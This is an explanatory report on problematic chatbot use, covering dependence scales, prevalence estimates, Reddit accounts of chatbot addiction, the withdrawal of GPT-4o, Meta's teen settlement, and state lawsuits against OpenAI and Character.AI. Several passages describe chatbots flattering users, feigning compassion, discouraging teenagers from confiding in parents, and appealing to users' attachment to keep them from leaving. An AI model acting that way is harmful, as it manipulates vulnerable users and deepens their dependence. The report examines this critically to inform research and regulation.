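The withdrawal item follows the wording of a real scale, and the others are illustrative. In gambling, these symptoms point to a problem partly because gambling has few practical uses. A person who has to keep betting more is losing more money, but a person who uses a chatbot for more tasks may simply be getting more done. Someone whose chatbot use is a problem could therefore give the same answers as someone who just finds the chatbot useful.

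One survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe shows how this can happen. According to Vasiliu, it classed 32.7 per cent of them as having addictive patterns, and the evidence of compulsive checking was an average of 18.3 interactions with AI a day. A student could reach that number in a morning by working through a set of chemistry problems.

Researchers usually defend a scale by showing that its items agree with each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, adapted eight items from earlier work on internet and smartphone overuse, covering matters such as loss of control, overreliance and reduced independent thinking. Their scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, which counts as excellent. When all items vary equally, alpha is

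α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between two of them. With eight items, an alpha of 0.91 needs an average correlation of only about 0.56. Eight questions about how much someone loves football could easily reach it. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but not that the something is a disorder.

To show that, researchers would have to compare scores with an independent judgement, such as interviews by clinicians who don't know the scores. They would also need to agree on how to use the scales. The trial by MIT and OpenAI used five answer options per item of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, while a later survey of young adults used four, so their scores are not directly comparable.

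### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers should not call heavy chatbot use an addiction. They found at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all built on the criteria for substance use disorders. They write that a behaviour should be called addictive only when there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that research on chatbots has not provided this evidence.

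They place the idea in a long history of moral panics about new technology. They worry that a student who uses ChatGPT every day might receive treatment he doesn't need, and that governments might restrict a tool that does most people good. The diagnosis could also distract from the underlying problem. If someone talks to a chatbot all night because she is depressed, treating her chatbot use as the illness could leave the depression untreated.

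Some researchers take the opposite view. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review published in July, quotes a 2025 paper which asserts that the field now recognises AI dependency as "a specific form of behavioral addiction". Neither of the main diagnostic manuals classifies it that way. The World Health Organization's manual includes gaming disorder, while the American one lists it only as a condition for further study. A behaviour can therefore cause serious problems for years before psychiatrists agree on how to classify it.

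Vasiliu agrees that nobody has established a disorder, but he wants clinicians to watch for people who have lost control or can no longer function. He treats problematic use as a range from harmless enthusiasm to impairment. He describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed that he would replace them with two sisterly characters and avoid romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days.

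That case meets part of the sceptics' standard, because the man was distressed and his work suffered. It doesn't show that the chatbot caused his condition, or that cases like his are common. His psychiatrist helped him without first deciding whether chatbot addiction exists, which suggests that much of the dispute is more about research and policy than about care.

The sceptics have the better case on the diagnosis. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, 21 of them from 2025. Nearly all of the 37 were surveys, and most questioned people only once. Such studies can't establish impaired control or lasting harm, but they also can't rule out serious cases. In the Zimbabwean survey, 65.8 per cent of students said they had tried and failed to use AI less. That could be a sign of impaired control or of coursework that is hard to finish on time without AI, and the questionnaire can't distinguish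 between the two.

### Compulsion, reliance and attachment

Part of the confusion comes from researchers using the same words for different problems. Dagnino and colleagues found that some of the papers treated "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, while another, also from 2025, described dependence as generally less severe. One study of "reliance" in fact measured emotional bonding, and one of "problematic use" was about cheating and plagiarism. Vasiliu's own definitions are not quite consistent, because he ranks dependence as more severe than problematic use but requires distress or impairment only for problematic use.

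Dagnino and colleagues therefore sorted the studies by what their questions measured, and arrived at three main groups:

- **Compulsive use** is the closest to behavioural addiction. Studies link it with depression, loneliness, social anxiety and a wish to escape.
- **Cognitive reliance** means handing over tasks that people would otherwise think through themselves. Studies link it with academic stress and trust in AI, and with weaker skills and worse performance when AI is unavailable.
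- **Emotional dependence** means needing the chatbot for comfort or company. Studies link it with loneliness, anxious attachment and seeing the chatbot as human.

One person can have all three problems, but they need different remedies. A daily time limit might help someone who can't stop chatting, but it wouldn't help a student who gets every essay plan from Claude in two minutes. Making a chatbot less warm might reduce emotional dependence without changing cognitive reliance.

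The comparison with social media and gambling fits compulsive use best. Cognitive reliance is more like reliance on calculators and satellite navigation, and a company could increase it without engagement optimisation, just by improving its answers. A survey that combines the three into one score can't show which kind of product design, if any, is at fault.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

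Most scales start from what clinicians know about addiction. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) instead started by asking users what dependence meant to them. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, and the researchers compared their answers on existing scales with everyone else's. The table gives the median answers, where 1 is the strongest disagreement.

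| Item | Highest possible answer | Called themselves dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Relies too much on chatbots | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feels uneasy or upset without them | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Always needs them to be available | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Could not bear to lose access | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Is emotionally dependent on them | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The people who called themselves dependent scored higher on most of these items, so the scales captured some of what they meant. But their overall scores stayed on the "disagree" side, so a researcher using only the scales would have concluded that few of them had a problem. Milton and colleagues see this as a sign that the scales don't match young people's experience.

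Surprisingly, the typical person who felt dependent on chatbots disagreed that they relied on them too much. This makes sense if dependence and overuse are separate. People who wear glasses, for example, depend on them without thinking they wear them too much. Some of the 74 may have been stating a fact about their lives rather than complaining.

Others were clearly complaining. In written answers, participants described going to a chatbot first for every question, handing over decisions and schoolwork, and feeling their abilities fade. A programmer had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent more time reviewing the chatbot's code and less time writing their own. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so most of what these people called dependence was cognitive reliance. Scales based on addiction or unhappy love affairs include few questions about this kind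 of reliance.

The dependent group used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not differ significantly between them. Reminders to take a break during long sessions would therefore miss many dependent users. Of 15 design features, only a chatbot's validation of users' thoughts and feelings had a clearly different effect on the two groups, with dependent users saying it somewhat increased their use. That fits the experiments on sycophancy, although people are often poor judges of why they do things.

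The 74 people make up about a quarter of the sample, but that is not an estimate of how common dependence is. The researchers recruited only regular users, partly through a newsletter for interns at Microsoft, where several of the researchers worked. Symptoms and complaints also failed to match among phone users in the field experiments, but in the opposite direction. Most had supposed signs of addiction, and only a minority felt that their phones made their lives worse.

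### Why the published rates disagree

The rates in these studies differ by a factor of more than 200:

| Group | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in one week | Signs of heightened emotional attachment in conversations | 0.15% |
| Chinese university students | Membership of a "high-risk" group | 14.6% |
| Chinese adolescents | AI dependence on a questionnaire | 17.1%, then 24.2% a semester later |
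| Zimbabwean undergraduates | Addictive patterns on a questionnaire | 32.7% |

OpenAI's software was designed to identify people who had put the chatbot ahead of their relationships or obligations. The questionnaires could also count students who relied on AI for homework, so the lowest and highest rates could both be roughly accurate measures of different things.

Zhang and colleagues got the 14.6 per cent figure with a method that sorts people into groups with similar answers, and they chose the version with four groups. The method does not test whether anyone in the highest group has a disorder. Three of the six measures that defined the groups were academic anxiety, sleep problems and psychological distress, so the "high-risk" students were bound to have poor mental health on average. The result is therefore not evidence that problematic AI use and poor mental health go together.

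Even a fairly accurate questionnaire would exaggerate how common a rare problem is. Suppose 1 per cent of students have serious trouble with AI, and a scale correctly classifies 90 per cent of them and 90 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 0.9 per cent of students correctly and 9.9 per cent wrongly, for an apparent rate of nearly 11 per cent. Researchers can't correct for this without knowing how often the scale is wrong, and finding that out requires an accepted way to decide who has the problem.

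None of these figures credibly estimates how common dependence is in the population, and Vasiliu describes consistent epidemiological studies as scarce. A credible estimate would need a random sample of the public that includes people who don't use chatbots, separate questions for compulsion, reliance and attachment, and clinical interviews with some high scorers and some low scorers. To measure overuse, a chatbot company could copy the experiment that offered people limits on their phones.

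## User accounts, lawsuits and settlements

Forum posts, interviews and court records can show what happened to individual users, which a score on a dependence scale doesn't, but many of them concern people who came forward because something had gone wrong.

### People who call themselves addicted

For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, which appeared at the CHI conference in 2026, Shen, Yoon and colleagues searched Reddit for discussions of chatbot addiction. They kept 334 posts and comments, written between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and April 2025, in which people described a problem of their own. The entries came from 14 forums and included three types of case:

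| Type | What the person does | Entries | Design features users blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | Becomes absorbed in invented stories and characters | 125 | Customisation, several chats at once |
| Pseudosocial companion | Treats the chatbot as a partner, friend or relative | 86 | Agreeableness, humanlike emotional appeals |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | Keeps asking questions at the expense of work or health | 13 | Instant answers |

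The other 110 entries had no clear type. The proportions depend heavily on which forums the researchers searched, so they don't show which type is most common among chatbot users.

Role-players mostly blamed the freedom to get exactly the story they wanted, which has little in common with a slot machine. In 22 entries, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One had long had this problem and found that it became far more intense when they used a chatbot modelled on a public figure they already fantasised about. Such accounts suggest how a chatbot could make an existing problem worse, but they don't show how often this happens.

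The researchers also recorded that Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". This warning was part of the app's account-deletion screen, so the company is plainly responsible for the wording. It is harder to tell whether a company intended its companion chatbot to produce messages urging users to stay. The warning appeals to users' attachment just after they have decided to leave, which makes it one of the clearer examples of exploitative design in a chatbot product.

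Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The most common was preoccupation with the chatbot (109 entries), followed by conflict with other parts of life (63), difficulty managing emotions (47), failed attempts to cut down (45) and distress when unable to use it (38). The researchers did not find the usual form of tolerance, in which people need more and more time to get the same effect. Instead, people opened more conversations or used chatbots for more purposes.

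Shen and colleagues see these accounts as evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. However, they searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", then coded the posts using symptoms from addiction research, so the posts were bound to resemble addiction in some ways. No clinician examined the people who wrote them. Some people did describe neglecting schoolwork or relationships and being unable to stop, which weakens the claim that nobody suffers serious consequences.

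### What helped people stop

In 79 entries, people said whether something they tried had helped. The most common approach was to cut down or quit, often by deleting the app. People called this helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. Finding a substitute seemed to work better, especially for role-players. They wrote their own stories, drew, played games or took up hobbies, and called this helpful in 18 of 19 entries.

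Spending more time with other people helped in all four companion cases where someone reported trying it, and in none of the three role-play cases. If the type of problem made no difference, this split would occur one time in 35. But the researchers compared many strategies and types, so a few patterns like this could easily arise by chance. People who have recovered may also be more likely to write about what they tried.

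Still, it makes sense that someone who misses storytelling would need a different substitute from someone who misses company. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning people who want to quit to a writing group, a social activity or a time limit.

### When the alternative is no help at all

People who post about addiction already consider their use a problem. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 18 American adults who used general assistants at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. Over six months, eight of them also kept four-week diaries, seven joined focus groups and eight gave exit interviews.

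Most participants started with practical tasks, such as work assignments or planning, and gradually began to discuss personal matters. The researchers call this "relational drift". One participant noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" A company that sorts users into practical and emotional groups when they sign up would miss this change.

Participants described benefits, including immediate replies, help with putting feelings into words and a listener who didn't judge them. Many had few other options. Some had lost their insurance or faced waiting lists of several months, and one couldn't afford $200 for therapy even after a provider offered a discount. Others had friends but didn't want to burden them. One remote worker used Claude as a "pseudo friend".

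They also worried about dependence, one-sided validation and privacy, and some kept using the chatbots anyway. Vecchione and colleagues see this as a constrained choice. This complicates the usual test for overuse, because what people would choose on reflection depends on what else is available. Someone might wish they talked to ChatGPT less and still be right to keep talking to it until they can see a therapist. Taking the chatbot away would end the overuse but leave that person with less support.

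The researchers blame the drift on humanlike cues, automatic validation, constant availability and the lack of encouragement to stop. The interviews show how people experienced these features, but not whether companies added them to increase engagement. They also can't show how common the drift is, because everyone in the study already used a chatbot for emotional support. Among the heavy ChatGPT users whom Phang and colleagues followed, signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or declined.

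### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It had tried to do so in August 2025, but users complained and it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. By February, 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Some of them protested and described the withdrawal as the loss of a friend or partner.

The percentage makes this group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent was several hundred thousand people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so if one user in 20 paid for a subscription, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it.

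But the figure doesn't measure dependence. It includes people who liked GPT-4o's writing style and were only mildly annoyed to switch to another model, and it leaves out people who were attached to GPT-4o but used it only at weekends. The public distress does show that some people had become dependent on a general assistant. They were attached to a particular model, and having a more capable one in the same app did not console them.

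A company could withdraw a model from users in random order over several months, offer support to those who want it, and compare the wellbeing of users who have lost the model with that of users who still have it. This would show whether distress at losing the model lasts, and whether some people end up better off.

### What a jury decides

Courts have examined engagement design mainly in social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in the case of a 20-year-old known as K.G.M. According to TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits*, the jury found that Meta had knowingly designed its apps to be addictive to children and teenagers and had endangered K.G.M.'s mental health. Thousands of similar cases were pending. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, Meta had lost a child-safety case to the state of New Mexico. That case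 led to a judgment of nearly $1 billion in August, according to the privacy group EPIC.

A verdict like K.G.M.'s is stronger evidence than an accusation, because both sides can call witnesses and challenge each other's evidence. But a civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not in one person's case. The jurors did not estimate how many teenagers the apps harm, and calling a product addictive in court is not a clinical diagnosis.

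The verdict is therefore compatible with the small average effects in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, because an average effect can be small even if a few people are seriously harmed. Those experiments also included only adults, while K.G.M.'s case was about effects on children and teenagers.

Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew because they can force it to hand over internal documents. EPIC wrote that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, which showed that it understood the risks its designs posed to minors. Such documents can establish that a company continued a practice after being warned about it. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the company did, since its researchers can mistake correlation for cause.

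### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' federal trial against Meta began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's safety record in testimony on 25 August. Meta settled the next day. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement is not a finding that its apps are addictive.

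Users under 18 will have two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees to looser rules. Meta will also turn off most notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and give teenagers the option of a chronological feed. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that time spent on messages, or on videos of at least 22 minutes, doesn't count towards the two hours. Meta must pause teenagers' use after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and show them a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use.

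Reports of the cost differ. New Jersey's attorney general put the maximum at $17.1 billion, while Meta gave a figure of about $18 billion. The payments listed in the settlement's exhibits add up as follows:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion | $16.68 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion | – | $0.08 billion |
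| Separate complaints about Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion | – | $0.46 billion |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion | $17.21 billion |

The remaining difference comes from Texas. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas made its own deal worth more than $1 billion, while the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas's separate deal is also why the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) mentions 51 attorneys general, while Meta (2026) counts 52.

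The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate the instalments would equal about 0.5 per cent of its annual advertising revenue. The restrictions on use may therefore change Meta's products more than the payments do.

### Why the settlement depends on rivals

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent restrictions on teenagers and the most profitable of them take on comparable payments. If all three adopt the restrictions, Meta's limits also tighten to an hour a day on each app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

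This condition addresses the problem that a teenager who reaches Meta's limit can open TikTok instead. In the deactivation experiment, people who left Instagram spent just as long on their phones as before because they used other apps. A cap on total time across platforms, like the one in Ichihashi and Kim's model, would prevent this switching.

The settlement's rules for when a new social media platform counts as a rival exclude products whose main function is an AI chatbot. Even if every social media company joins, teenagers will still be able to talk to a companion app at one in the morning. Some may move from feeds to chatbots as a result, and researchers could look for this shift when the limits begin.

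In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that the agreement leaves infinite scroll in place, and Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law argues that it relies too much on parents. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits.

It is too early to know whether the limits work. The deadline for the pauses is late December 2026, and the other main product changes are due over the following months. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the pauses affect the heaviest teenage users, which would be among the best evidence on this kind of intervention. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies social media, expects the audit reports to be confidential. The settlement will also fund a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online, according to Scientific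 American, so some results may still become public.

### Allegations against chatbot companies

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company had preyed on children. In November 2025, Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that minors "have become addicted" to ChatGPT, and that its memory of earlier chats increases users' engagement. Shanley, in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, also reports the allegation that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to increase use and subscription revenue. For everything except OpenAI's public statements, the attorney general relies on "information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes to be true without first-hand knowledge.

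Other evidence offers limited support for these claims. Memory had almost no effect on attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and subscription revenue gives OpenAI a reason to keep customers but not to prolong their conversations.

According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of flattery, because the right answer to many questions is yes. Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human judgements is much better evidence.

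On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it feign compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). British Columbia had sued the company in September, and there were dozens of private suits by then (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

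Public evidence shows that OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite testers' doubts, but it does not establish the claim that the company intended ChatGPT to be overly agreeable. Whether the company intended this may matter more in court than in judging whether the design was exploitative.

Internal documents could settle some of these questions. In June, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) connects the subpoena to ChatGPT's engagement hooks, memory and agreeable tone. The most useful records would be the A/B tests of GPT-4o and any discussion of why one version brought more people back.

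### OpenAI's answer and the sceptics

In response to the eight states, OpenAI said it has built protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and wants rules for the whole industry. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity.

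If these figures are right, they are strong evidence that the typical teenager doesn't overuse ChatGPT. A two-hour limit like Meta's would not affect most teenagers. But the average doesn't rule out a serious problem among a few. If 95 per cent of teenagers used ChatGPT for 8 minutes a day and 5 per cent used it for 140 minutes, the average would be 14.6 minutes. OpenAI could answer this objection by publishing the full distribution of daily use.

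*Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the problems in Florida's suit "purported" and suggests that other plaintiffs will use the suit as a playbook. Six weeks later, the eight states sued on similar grounds. Suits that borrow each other's arguments are not independent evidence, so nine states making the same claim do not amount to nine separate confirmations of it.

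The number of tragic cases is also a poor guide to how much harm chatbots cause. If one person in 10,000 had a severe mental breakdown each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 100,000 people among a billion users, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand. Dozens of lawsuits could therefore arise even if chatbots did no harm, or if they did a great deal and few of the people affected found a lawyer.

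Individual cases can still show how harm might happen. A chatbot transcript records what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied, often over several months. If Arizona produces a transcript in which ChatGPT tells a teenager to hide something from their parents, that will be enough to establish that it happened. A transcript can't show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot, but researchers can test for the specific behaviour it records, and developers can correct it.

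### Laws on engagement design

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Companies must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal messages, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

An earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators dropped that clause. The part about rewards would have applied to little in an ordinary conversation, because users who seek comfort from a chatbot nearly always get it. The part about encouraging use could have covered an app that pleads with users to stay, but it might also have covered a language tutor that suggests another lesson.

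The reminders that remain are easier to enforce, but they will probably do little to reduce dependence. Someone who opens a companion app 20 times a day for five minutes might never see one. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a flattering reply came from an AI did not reduce the reply's influence.

European regulators are looking more directly at design. In July 2026, the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications in preliminary findings on addictive design in social media. Regulators taking a similar approach to chatbots would need to target different features, such as replies that ignore a user's goodbye, unrequested messages from a character, and account-deletion screens that appeal to love.
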